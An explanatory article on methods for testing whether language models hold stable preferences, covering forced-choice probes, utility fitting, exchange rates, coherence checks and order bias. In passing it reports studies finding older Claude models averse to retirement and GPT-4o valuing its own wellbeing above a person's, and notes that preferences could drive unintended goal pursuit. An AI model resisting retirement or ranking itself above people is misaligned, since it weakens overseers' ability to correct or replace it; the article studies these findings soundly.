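# Testing whether AI systems have stable preferences: probe design, blind rating and preregistered thresholds

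## What would count as a stable preference in an AI system?

A preference is a disposition to choose one option over another. Researchers look for preferences in language models, the text-generating systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. They ask a model to choose between two outcomes (tasks or states of the world), repeat this over many pairs, and report the pattern of answers as the model's preferences. Each question or task they use for this is called a probe.

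A preference is stable if it stays the same under changes that should not matter, such as rewording the question, and responds to changes that should, such as having to give up more to get the preferred option. Stability matters because a pattern in the answers can come from the probe as easily as from the model. For example, a model that tends to name whichever option comes first will appear to prefer the same option consistently if nobody swaps the order.

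### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model takes in a text, called the prompt, and computes a probability for every word or word-piece that could come next. Software then picks the next one at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Because the choice is random, the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs.

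A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest continuation. Suppose a prompt offers options A and B, and the network gives them raw scores a and b. At temperature T, the probability of answering A is

1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)/T))

If A's score is one point higher than B's, the model answers A 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5 and 62% at temperature 2. At temperature 1, two runs of the same prompt give different answers about 39% of the time, and five runs all give A only about one time in five. The retest baseline is the rate at which answers change when a researcher only repeats the prompt. To show that a rewording changed a model's answer, a researcher has to show that answers change more often with the rewording than with repetition alone.

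Some variation remains even at a temperature of zero, where the software always takes the likeliest continuation. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines, traces it mainly to server load. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add up numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order gives a slightly different sum, which can change which continuation ranks first when two are nearly tied. According to the programming site Real Python, Anthropic's interface rejects any temperature other than 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6, so a researcher studying those models has to ask each question many times and count the answers.

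The probabilities come from two main phases of training. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that this teaches it to simulate the characters who appear in those documents. In post-training, developers adjust the network using dialogues between a user and one character, the Assistant, and reinforce the replies they want from it. On this account, the network answers a question such as "which task would you rather do?" as the Assistant would. Marks and colleagues think it reasonable to talk about the Assistant's preferences, as one might talk about Hamlet's, but riskier to attribute preferences to the underlying network. They leave open whether post-training also gives the network goals of its own, so even a very steady answer leaves some doubt about whether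 the preference is the Assistant's or the network's.

### A pattern of choice, or something that drives it

In the weak sense of "preference", a model prefers A to B if it reliably chooses A over B. In the strong sense, some state of the model causes those choices, and the model will pursue A even when that means giving something up.

Philosophers disagree about which of these a desire requires. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) sorts the main theories by how much they require of a system. For Robert Stalnaker, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. For Daniel Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent predicts its behaviour well. Neither theory requires a particular internal structure, so a fairly simple system can have desires. The paper gives the example of a simulated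 town whose residents run on a language model. One resident, whose written description included the goal of throwing a Valentine's Day party, invited everyone in town and asked them what activities they would like. On these undemanding theories, the resident had a desire to throw the party.

Dennett holds that a system can be said to have beliefs and desires only where this explains it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. This is his reply to the worry that even a thermometer might qualify. Other theories require more. Representationalists look for the right kind of state inside the system. Hedonic theorists hold that desiring something means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have come about, and a system without consciousness could not feel pleasure.

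Zhou and Ackerman (2026) point out in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* that pairwise choices show how a model ranks outcomes but not whether it will do anything to obtain the ones it ranks highly. The seven models they tested did not write better when success would bring about a highly ranked outcome. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, use a working definition close to the weak sense: a model has stable preferences if its stated preferences correlate with its choices in a task and its reports about itself stay consistent across versions of a questionnaire. They acknowledge that on more demanding views their results are not strong evidence of preferences.

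That seems the right way to proceed, provided nobody quotes a weak-sense result as a strong-sense one. The strong sense also combines two things that need different evidence: a willingness to give something up for what is preferred, and an inner cause. The willingness can be observed in behaviour. The inner cause is harder to establish, because more than one internal mechanism can produce the same choices.

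### Reliability and validity

A bathroom scale is reliable if it shows the same weight twice in a row, and valid if that number is the person's actual weight. A scale that always reads three kilos too heavy is reliable but not valid. Using it again will not reveal the error, but checking it against a scale of a different make probably would.

Like the faulty scale, a model that always answers "A" is completely reliable, but its answers carry no information about the outcomes. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, applies this lesson to whole instruments, where an instrument is the combination of probe type, answer format and scoring rule. No instrument can establish its own validity, because the check needs at least one other instrument.

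Tagliabue and Dung rely on the same reasoning when they compare what models say with what models do. If several independent measures agree across many conditions, the best explanation is that they all measure the same thing. The measures must be independent because measures that share a flaw can also agree. Tagliabue and Dung also warn against concluding from inconsistent answers that a model has no preference, since it may have one that it cannot report.

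### Which changes should matter

Suppose a model's stated preference is to write a poem rather than repair a spreadsheet. The table lists the changes this preference should survive if it is stable, roughly from mildest to most demanding.

| Change | Example | What a different answer would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Ask the identical question in a new conversation | The random draw decided it, perhaps because the two options are nearly tied |
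| Option order | List the spreadsheet first | The position of the options matters |
| Paraphrase | Ask "which would you sooner do?" instead of "which do you prefer?" | The answer hangs on particular words |
| Answer format | Ask for a rating of each task out of ten instead of a letter | The form of the reply matters |
| Surrounding task | Let the choice come up while the model plans a user's working day | The preference is tied to one setting |
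| Instrument | Ask how many poems the model would give up to avoid one spreadsheet | The method of measurement produced the ranking |
| Chance to act | Put both tasks in a queue and let the model open one | The preference exists only in what the model says |

The first four changes leave the choice itself the same, so an answer that shifts by more than the retest baseline is fairly direct evidence against a stable preference. Changes to the surrounding task are harder to judge, because a new setting can bring in a good reason to choose differently. Someone with a stable preference for wine over water will still order water before driving home. A researcher who treats a shift as a failure therefore has to argue that the new setting brought in no such reason. A model that fails at the last step may still have a preference in the weak sense, at least as a pattern in its answers to questions,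 but the failure undercuts the claim that it will act to get what it ranks highly.

Surviving all seven changes is still not enough to make an answer a stable preference, because an answer can stay the same without expressing any preference. When Hung asked eight models directly for the rate at which they would trade one outcome against another, Claude Opus 4.8 gave exactly zero on every answer that could be scored. Those answers were consistent but did not distinguish one outcome from another.

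A good test therefore includes positive controls, which are changes that ought to alter the answer. The researcher might make the user wait an hour if the model chooses the poem, or add that a hospital uses the spreadsheet to calculate drug doses. Tagliabue and Dung built costs and rewards into their experiment because it is evidence of a stable preference if a single coherent ordering of preferences can explain how a model trades its favourite options against them. A model that keeps choosing the poem whatever the drawbacks may have an extremely strong preference for poetry, but more likely the drawbacks don't affect its answers at all. In that case, the researcher has learned little about what the model would give up for a poem.

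### People are not constant either

It would be unfair to hold models to a standard of consistency that people don't meet. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the programmes were described in terms of lives saved, 72% chose the one that would save 200 people for certain over one with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. When the same programmes were described in terms of deaths, so that the first meant 400 people would certainly die, only 22% chose it.

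Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found something similar when they changed how they measured preference, in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). They offered people pairs of bets, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 against a 33% chance of winning $16, with a small loss otherwise. Many people chose the safer bet but then, when asked to price both, set a higher selling price on the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 participants did this every time they had chosen the safer bet.

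People's preferences are not perfectly constant either, so one reversal does not show that a model has no preferences. But both experiments used options that were close to tied. Each disease programme saves 200 people on average, and the two bets are worth $3.95 and $3.94. It is hard to imagine a rewording that would make most people prefer saving 100 lives for certain to saving 200 for certain. If a model reverses itself between outcomes that it ranks far apart, the fact that people also reverse themselves is a weak defence.

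Slovic and others later concluded that people often construct a preference as they answer a question instead of looking up one they already had. If models do the same, a probe helps create the preference it is supposed to measure, and the useful question is how much it contributes. Researchers can ask a model the same question thousands of times, with no memory carried over between conversations, and so separate chance variation from the effect of the wording in a way that is rarely possible with people. They can then set numerical criteria for how much inconsistency to tolerate.

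### What depends on the answer

Companies have already begun to act on measured preferences. In August 2025 Anthropic let two of its models end a conversation in rare cases of persistent abuse. Anthropic based the decision partly on tests of the models' self-reported and behavioural preferences, which found "a robust and consistent aversion to harm" (*Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset*, 2025).

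Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) followed three months later. The company promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to record any preferences about the development and use of future models, but it did not promise to act on them. In a pilot interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6's answers about its own retirement were broadly neutral. Its requests included a standard interview procedure, which Anthropic then developed.

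By February 2026, Anthropic had given Claude Opus 3 its own blog. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, interviewers asked the model about its preferences before its retirement, and it expressed an interest in sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works". The blog was the interviewers' idea, and although the model agreed to it, one conversation can't show whether it would have agreed just as readily to something else. Anthropic concedes that interviews are an imperfect method and that the context can bias the answers.

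People can also draw opposite conclusions from the same kind of measurement. Fiora Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, reports that older Claude models are strongly averse to retirement and that newer ones are much less so. Anthropic has said that it wants to train models to relate to retirement more positively, so it could count this as progress. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company. To decide between these interpretations, researchers first have to show that the aversion and its decline still appear when they ask about retirement in a different way.

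Safety arguments also depend on preferences. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly et al., 2026) argues that a model cannot strategically pursue goals its developers did not intend unless its preferences influence its behaviour. If they do, users may get better or worse help for reasons they cannot see, and tests of the model's capabilities may partly measure its preferences. Preferences that influence behaviour in this way are close to preferences in the strong sense, and steady answers to questionnaires cannot establish that a model has them.

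Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who went on to head Microsoft AI, thinks this line of inquiry starts from a mistake. In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Suleyman (2026) writes that AIs "do not have innate preferences or underlying motivations" and describes them as sequence completion engines that follow instructions and accomplish goals set by humans. He thinks preferences generally arise from something like the biological drive to stay alive and keep the body in balance, which language models lack. He also considers the evidence circular. Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution that discusses Claude's possible moral status and the preferences it may develop. Suleyman argues that when Claude later talks in those terms, it is repeating its training, so its words aren't evidence of anything.

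The circularity argument is a good reason not to take a model's remarks about its inner life at face value, including those in retirement interviews. It has less force against a measured pattern of choices between poems and spreadsheets. Suleyman's denial also depends heavily on the word "innate". A disposition that comes from training is still a disposition, just as a taste picked up in childhood is still a taste, so he could accept every weak-sense finding and keep his view. The argument does suggest a test. If training has taught a model only a way of talking, its stated preferences should survive rewording but fail once the model has to give something up to act on them. Passing that test would not prove him wrong, though, because post-training shapes what models do as well as what they say, and trained compliance is one of several rival explanations for a consistent choice.

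## How are a model's choices turned into preference scores?

In the most common method, researchers collect a model's choices across thousands of pairs of outcomes, then look for a set of numbers, one per outcome, that would account for those choices. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the version that Zhou and Ackerman, among others, have since followed.

### From answers to probabilities

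Mazeika and colleagues put together 500 outcomes, each a short sentence. In some the model receives something ("You receive a kayak"), in others it spends hours on a task, and in others the world changes (global poverty falls by 10%, or an asteroid devastates the Earth). They showed the model two outcomes as options A and B, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and told it to reply with only the letter. This is a forced choice, a probe that offers two options and no way to decline or express indifference.

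The researchers sent each prompt ten times at temperature 1.0 to average out the randomness in the model's answers. They also swapped the order of the two options and pooled the answers. For example, if a model picks a horse over a kayak nine times out of ten when the horse comes first and six times out of ten when it comes second, the pooled result is 15 out of 20, a probability of 0.75. Pooling cancels out any tendency to pick the first option, though whether such a tendency is harmless is disputed.

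With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs, and asking about each of them 20 times would take about 2.5 million answers. Some researchers do ask about every pair when the list is short. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) covers all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios, with ten queries for each. Mazeika and colleagues instead let early answers determine which pairs to ask about next:

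1. Compare every outcome with the same small number of randomly chosen partners.
2. Fit provisional utilities to the answers. A utility is a number given to an outcome so that higher numbers go with outcomes the model chooses more often.
3. Find pairs whose provisional utilities are close together and whose members have so far appeared in few comparisons.
4. Ask the model about a batch of those pairs, fit the utilities again, and return to step 3.

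The procedure rarely selects pairs like the asteroid and the kayak, where the answer is obvious. With the same number of questions, it produced more accurate utilities than choosing pairs at random.

### Fitting the utilities

The fitting step uses a model of choice that goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in the 1920s. It treats the utility of an outcome as a quantity that varies a little each time the question comes up. For outcome x, the utility follows a bell curve with mean μx and variance σx². The mean is the score that researchers report, and the variance describes how much the utility wobbles around it. On each occasion, the model picks whichever outcome happens to have the higher utility at that moment. If the two utilities vary independently, the probability of choosing x over y is

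P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the horse's mean is 1 higher than the kayak's and both variances are 1, the fraction is 1/√2, or about 0.71, and Φ(0.71) is about 0.76. The model should choose the horse 76% of the time, close to the 15 out of 20 above. With a gap of 2 and the same variances, that would rise from 76% to 92%. With a gap of 1 and variances of 4, it would fall from 76% to 64%.

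In practice, the researcher works backward from how often the model chose each option to the means and variances. A computer starts with a guess at these values, calculates the predicted probability for every pair in the data, and adjusts the values until the predictions are as close as possible to the observed choices. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) simplifies the task by fixing every variance at 1, so the worked example above applies to every pair. It estimates the means of 500 items from 12,500 comparisons, about a tenth of all possible pairs.

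Only differences between utilities affect the predictions, so the zero point is arbitrary. Zhou and Ackerman set the average utility in each of their lists to zero. For the model DeepSeek V3.2, saving 60 humans then scored +3.23 and saving one jellyfish scored −2.17. The negative score means that saving the jellyfish ranks below the average of a list made up entirely of rescues, not that the model would rather the jellyfish died. Because the unit is arbitrary as well as the zero point, a utility of 2 does not mean twice as much preference as a utility of 1, and the same number can mean different things in two separate fits.

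### Fit, transitivity and completeness

Researchers can fit utilities to any set of answers, including random ones. To test whether the utilities capture a real pattern in the model's choices, they hold back some pairs, fit the utilities to the rest and predict the model's choices on the held-back pairs. A prediction is correct if the model chose the outcome with the higher mean utility more than half the time. Mazeika and colleagues found that the accuracy of these predictions rose steadily with model scale.

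Accuracy is a lenient measure because it counts a pair that the model decides 51 to 49 the same as one it decides 99 to 1. It also depends on how hard the pairs are to predict. In Zhou and Ackerman's fits, accuracy averaged 0.986 for outcomes about saving people of different religions and 0.921 for political policies. The religion list is probably easier to predict because it includes many comparisons between saving one person and saving a thousand.

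A second check is transitivity. Preferences are transitive if a model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If it prefers C to A instead, the three choices form a cycle, and no set of utilities can reproduce them. A model that chose at random would produce cycles in about a quarter of triples, since two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. In the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, less than 1% of triples formed cycles.

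Completeness is harder to check. Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the model either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are incomplete if the model has no attitude to some comparisons, but a forced choice produces a letter even then. Mazeika and colleagues therefore used the model's average confidence in its choices as a proxy for completeness, and found that larger models were more decisive and more consistent across variations of the same comparison. But indifference is compatible with completeness, so a decisive model does not necessarily have more complete preferences than a hesitant one.

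*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses a different stand-in, the share of the model's probability that falls on the offered answers. If 30% goes to something else, such as the first word of a refusal, the index is 0.7. This at least keeps refusals visible, whereas Zhou and Ackerman's scoring counts any reply that isn't a clear choice as half a vote for each option. In their data, a model that always refused to compare two religions would look the same as one that valued them equally.

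Mazeika and colleagues ran these tests on 18 open models, whose weights anyone can download, and 5 proprietary ones. They concluded that coherent value systems emerge in language models as the models get larger. The most capable models they tested, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, date from 2024, so they are old for this field.

Zhou and Ackerman tested seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, and replicated the finding that one ranking predicts most of a model's forced choices. They fitted utilities on four lists of 136 to 168 outcomes and held back 5% of the pairs. Accuracy on the held-back pairs averaged 0.944 and never fell below 0.889. The models also passed checks for transitivity. Within a single religion, species or country, utility rose almost perfectly with the number saved. The study did not test whether coherence grows with scale, and its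 lists were narrower than the original 500 outcomes.

### Exchange rates

The best-known results in *Utility Engineering* are exchange rates, such as how many lives in one country a model treats as equal to one life in another. The researchers did not ask for these directly. They included outcomes that differ only in quantity, fitted a utility to each, and then drew a curve through the utilities for each country:

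U(N) = a ln N + b

N is the number of lives and ln is the natural logarithm, so each doubling of N adds the same amount of utility. Setting the curves for two countries equal and solving for the numbers of lives gives an exchange rate.

For example, suppose both curves have a slope a of 0.5 and the first country's curve is 1.15 higher. The curves give equal values when the logarithm of the ratio between the numbers of lives is 1.15/0.5 = 2.3, or a ratio of about 10. The model would then "trade" ten lives in the second country for one in the first. If both variances are 1, the same gap means that the model picks the first country 79% of the time when the numbers are equal. Both results describe the same data, but the ten-to-one ratio sounds far more alarming. The ratio is also sensitive to small errors. If the gap were 1.35 instead of 1.15, the ratio would be about 15.

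Mazeika and colleagues used this method and found that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The researchers left out cases where the curve fitted the utilities poorly, and noted that the model might deny such preferences if asked outright.

Newer models still rank people by nationality. In Zhou and Ackerman's lists, the three highest-ranked outcomes for every model were rescues of 60 people from countries in Africa or Asia, such as Kenya, Sudan and Bangladesh. The rankings don't show why, though one possible reason is that the models consider these people most in need.

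This kind of exchange rate summarises many hypothetical choices, and nobody offered GPT-4o a trade. The prompt does not say what happens to the people in the option the model rejects, so the model may be choosing the better piece of news rather than deciding whom to save. Claude Opus 4.8's zeros in Hung's study suggest that the rate can also depend heavily on how a researcher obtains it.

### Making one option better

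Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue in *Incoherent Values?* that fitting utilities to a fixed list of outcomes is too easy a test, and that coherent values should also carry over to new cases. Suppose a model prefers A to B, and A+ is a version of A with more of whatever makes A good. The model should then prefer A+ to B. If it prefers B to A+, its preferences are circular: A+ over A, A over B, and B over A+.

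To look for such circles, *Incoherent Values?* took outcomes from the *Utility Engineering* list and turned each into a ladder of seven versions. In an example from the slides, the original outcome, "A human is happy for ten minutes", is the fourth rung. On the first rung the person feels only a faint flicker of contentment, and on the seventh a happiness more intense than anything they have ever felt. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, human reviewers went through them, and GPT-5.5 checked whether the rungs were in the right order. Of 146 ladders, 100 passed.

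The researchers then compared every rung with 30 fixed alternatives, asking each question 20 times, ten with the options in each order. As the rungs improve, the model should choose the ladder option at least as often as before. The main score, strict monotonicity, is the share of these seven-step sequences in which the rate of choosing the ladder option never falls.

When models compared two rungs of the same ladder, they agreed with the intended order 97.3% of the time. But when they compared rungs with the fixed alternatives, only 59.5% of sequences had no dips. For instance, when GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose between a person's happiness and saving one alligator from death, it chose the person less often when they were simply happy than when they felt only a "mild, low-key happiness". Since the models almost always put the rungs in the intended order, an unclear ladder doesn't fully explain the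 dips.

The results also cast doubt on the idea that coherence grows with scale. The table shows strict monotonicity for the six models that the researchers tested both with reasoning, where the model writes out its thinking before it answers, and without it.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
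| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

In the GPT-5.4 family, the middle-sized model scored highest in both columns. Reasoning greatly improved the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models and slightly improved those of two others, but lowered GLM's. Ajayi and colleagues point out that companies often train small models on the output of larger ones, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size.

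Strict monotonicity is hard to interpret as a score because it can be too harsh or too lenient. It is too harsh on small dips. If a model chooses one rung over the alternative 95% of the time and the next rung 90% of the time, the sequence fails, even though the model clearly prefers both rungs to the alternative. The preferences are circular only if the dip crosses 50%. Ajayi and colleagues report that most choices were close to unanimous, so many of the dips may be real reversals, but the score doesn't distinguish reversals from small dips. Most sequences did trend upward, and the closest curve without dips accounted for 93% of the variation on average.

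The score is too lenient on flat sequences. A model that picks the fixed alternative against all seven rungs has no dips, so it passes without showing any response to the improvements. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest strict monotonicity, but only 58% of its sequences had a statistically significant upward trend, the smallest share of any model. Its answers may be coherent, but many of its sequences did not test this.

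Comparisons between topics are even weaker. Ajayi and colleagues found the least coherence on religion and personal freedom, and argue that models reproduce real disagreements in their training data. But only one of the 100 ladders concerned religion, and only three concerned personal freedom. The rungs also differ in wording, not just intensity. For example, the original happiness outcome is a seven-word sentence among much longer ones. These differences in wording could explain some of the dips.

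These results are compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' finding of preference cycles in less than 1% of cases. Three outcomes drawn at random from a list of kayaks, elections and asteroids will usually differ greatly in utility, so they are easy to rank consistently. The ladders mostly compare neighbouring outcomes, and a single dip anywhere in the seven steps counts as a failure. Together, the studies suggest that models rank outcomes fairly dependably when the differences are large, but unreliably when they are small. Such rankings are a weak basis for exchange rates, which turn small differences in utility into large ratios.

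### Checking axioms on a finite set of choices

Counting cycles of three tests only one property of rational choice, so a model could pass and still violate another. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes borrowing tests from economics that avoid this problem. They rest on representation theorems, which state that a set of choices satisfies certain rules, or axioms, if and only if it could have come from maximising some objective. If the choices pass, no further test of the same data can show them to be irrational in that sense. The tests need no human judgement about which answers are right.

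One of these tests uses budgets. Suppose a model has $10 to spend on fruit. When apples cost $1 and pears $2, it buys two apples and four pears. When the prices are swapped, it buys four apples and two pears. It spends $10 each time, though the other basket would have cost $8. The first purchase implies that the model prefers the first basket, since it could have bought the second and kept $2, but the second purchase implies the opposite.

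The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference rules out contradictions of this kind, including those that span a long chain of purchases. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that choices satisfy it exactly when a utility function in which more is better could explain them all. A related index measures how serious a violation is. It is 0.8 in the fruit example because the contradiction disappears only if one ignores savings of up to 20%. Andrews cites earlier experiments in which GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997, better than people in comparable studies, but those experiments used only two goods and relatively few budgets.

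If a researcher forces a model to choose between every pair of options and finds no cycle of three, there are no larger cycles either. That guarantee fails if some pairs are missing, as they are when the researcher asks only about the most informative ones. For example, a model might prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. If nobody asked it to compare A with C or B with D, no three of its answers form a cycle, but no ranking fits all four. An exact check would look for cycles of any length.

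Choices between gambles allow further tests. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests completeness and transitivity alongside two axioms about risk, continuity and independence. Together, the four axioms imply that a model values a gamble at the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models came closer to valuing gambles this way. According to Andrews, *Sparks of Rationality* found widespread violations, though fewer in models that did more reasoning.

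Andrews also suggests describing the same formal problem in several ways and counting any contradiction between the answers as a violation. The test would then detect whether wording changes the model's answers, which a test with one fixed prompt cannot do. The model should keep the same role throughout, since its answers as a cautious pensioner may reasonably differ from its answers as a trader.

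Even a perfect score would leave most questions about the model's preferences unanswered. Many different utility functions can explain the same finite set of choices, and *Revealed Rationality* stresses that a coherent objective can still be a terrible one.

### One ranking, different answers

All these methods pool repeated answers, and pooling can create an order that few individual conversations follow. Suppose a model ranks three outcomes A, B, C in 60% of conversations and C, B, A in the other 40%. Across all conversations, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 60% of the time. These majority choices form a ranking with no cycles, and utilities fitted to them would predict the winner of every pair. But in any given conversation, a user would have a 40% chance of getting the opposite preferences.

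There is some evidence that real models behave like this. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. If a model has a single ranking with the same kind of random noise on every item, and it usually picks A over B and B over C, then it should pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The models broke this rule more often than chance would explain, even when the wording and the order of the options stayed fixed.

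Their test does not rule out the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, because that model gives each outcome its own variance. If A has a slightly higher mean than B but a far larger variance, A may beat C less reliably than B does, and the rule fails even though there is only one ranking. A true cycle is harder to reconcile with a single ranking. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

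Chawla and colleagues then fitted mixtures of up to five rankings, which assume the model picks one ranking at random before each answer. The mixtures often predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking. On the moral dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B needed one ranking, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed nearly five.

The extra rankings may not represent competing sets of values. Fitting DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about city populations also took several rankings, with Denver third in some and forty-first in another, which looks more like confusion about Denver's population. The researchers acknowledge that errors shared between comparisons could look like multiple rankings. Publishing only fitted utilities hides this variation, whatever its cause, so researchers should also report the spread of individual answers.

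We also can't tell from coherence what produced the ranking. Imagine a model that always picks the option with the longer description. If no two descriptions have the same number of words, its choices never form a cycle, and word count works as a utility that predicts every choice. The model would pass every check on its forced choices, including checks on held-out pairs. But if a researcher asked it to rate one outcome at a time out of ten, it would have no second description to compare, and its earlier coherence would give no basis for predicting the ratings.

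## How do option order and answer format change the result?

Mazeika and colleagues asked about every pair in both orders and pooled the answers, a standard precaution called counterbalancing. Any bias towards the first or second position then benefits both options equally, but the average can hide how the model answered in each order.

### What the average hides

Suppose a researcher asks a model to choose between outcomes x and y, many times in each order. The table shows how often three imaginary models would choose x.

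| Model | x listed first, as A | x listed second, as B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "A" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Picks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Prefers x, but leans strongly towards "A" | 98% | 12% | 55% |

The first two models both score 0.5, although one follows a rigid rule and the other chooses at random. The third has a clear preference that barely shows in the average. Its figures assume that x's raw score is one point higher than y's, which alone would make the model choose x 73% of the time at temperature 1, and that the option listed first, as A, gains three points. x therefore leads by four points when it comes first and trails by two when it comes second, so the model chooses it 98% of the time in the first case and 12% in the second.

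Anyone with both percentages can recover the preference from their log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which here come to about 4 and −2. Their mean, 1, is the preference, and half their difference, 3, is the lean. This calculation assumes that a model leans equally strongly on every pair. *DIAL* (2026), a method for correcting models that grade pieces of text, likewise estimates an order effect for each model separately from the scores.

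Some recent models still strongly favor an option because of its position. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, asked five models to choose between pairs of baby names, numbers and fictional cities, using 50 wordings and showing each pair in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever name came first 82% of the time. Order alone must therefore have decided at least 64% of its choices between names. Those choices split evenly between the two names in a pair once both orders are counted, so no preference among names could score above about 68%. In 65% of cases, Haiku chose the name that was more common among babies born in 2020. That is close to the maximum, so it indicates more than a mild preference.

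Averaging can also create false differences if the lean toward one position is stronger on some questions than on others. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyses experiments in which models chose between human-written and model-written texts. On the averaged scores, Llama 3.1 70B's preference for model-written product descriptions seemed weaker when it had written them itself, by 0.195 on a scale from 0 to 1. But order decided the choice in 72% of comparisons involving its own descriptions, against 26% for descriptions by other models. Among the items where Llama picked the same text in both orders, the difference was 0.019 in the opposite direction.

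### Letter or position

Mazeika and colleagues' prompts always label the first option A, so a bias toward the letter A produces the same answers as a bias toward the first option. Swapping the outcomes doesn't distinguish the two biases.

The evidence is mixed on whether an option's letter or its position matters more. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) cites earlier experiments that traced models' lean toward certain options to the letters themselves. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that models favoured early options in lists of up to 160. They still did so when the researchers reversed the numbering, so position was the main cause in that study.

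Mazeika and colleagues tried other labels, such as Red and Blue or One and Two, on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and the rankings of outcomes hardly changed. But the rankings come from averaged answers, so they would look much the same even if new labels had reversed a model's lean toward the first or second option. Chawla and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each option a random identifier and asking the model for the identifier of its choice.

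### Does "always A" mean "no preference"?

Mazeika and colleagues argue that order effects are mostly harmless. On pairs where GPT-4o had no firm preference, it often answered "A" in both orders, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". They interpret this as a learned way of expressing indifference when the prompt doesn't let a model say so.

Mazeika and colleagues give the example of a choice between a car and a sum of money. GPT-4o took the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. At $3,000, it answered "A" whichever option came first. The model therefore responds to the amount, and $3,000 seems to be near the point where it values the two options equally. The researchers also found that utilities predicted held-out choices much better when they averaged the answers over both orders, which counts "always A" as an even split.

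The better predictions from averaging both orders are weak evidence that the model is indifferent. If a model leans towards answering "A" for any reason, its answers from a single order contain an error that depends on which outcome came first. Averaging reduces that error whether the model is indifferent or has a slight preference that the lean overrides. The car example is also consistent with either explanation.

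*Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) distinguishes robust preferences, fragile preferences and indifference. A preference is robust if the model picks the same option in both orders at temperature zero. If the model picks the same position instead, the test is repeated at temperature 1 and the results are averaged over both orders. The preference is fragile if one option wins more often than the other, and the model is indifferent if neither does. The higher temperature helps because the added randomness sometimes overcomes the position bias, and it does so more often in favour of the option that the model prefers.

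In one experiment, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B chose which of two colours was better for a child's room. Each model judged four pairs, ranging from attractive to harsh. At temperature zero, the models picked the same position at least 98% of the time on all 12 pairs. At temperature 1, with 600 answers per pair, they showed a statistically significant colour preference on eight of the 12. Llama, for example, chose hot pink over burgundy 65% of the time. Five of the eight results would remain significant after a standard correction for running 12 tests. In a similar experiment with CVs, the models showed a preference on five of 12 pairs.

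Most of these preferences look small, but the lean makes them look smaller than they are. GPT-4o mini chose gentle coral over buttercream yellow 56% of the time, and chose whichever colour came first about 89% of the time. The log-odds calculation above suggests that without the lean it would have chosen coral about two times in three. Yin and colleagues picked pairs in which neither colour won consistently, so their results show that order can override a preference, but not how often it does.

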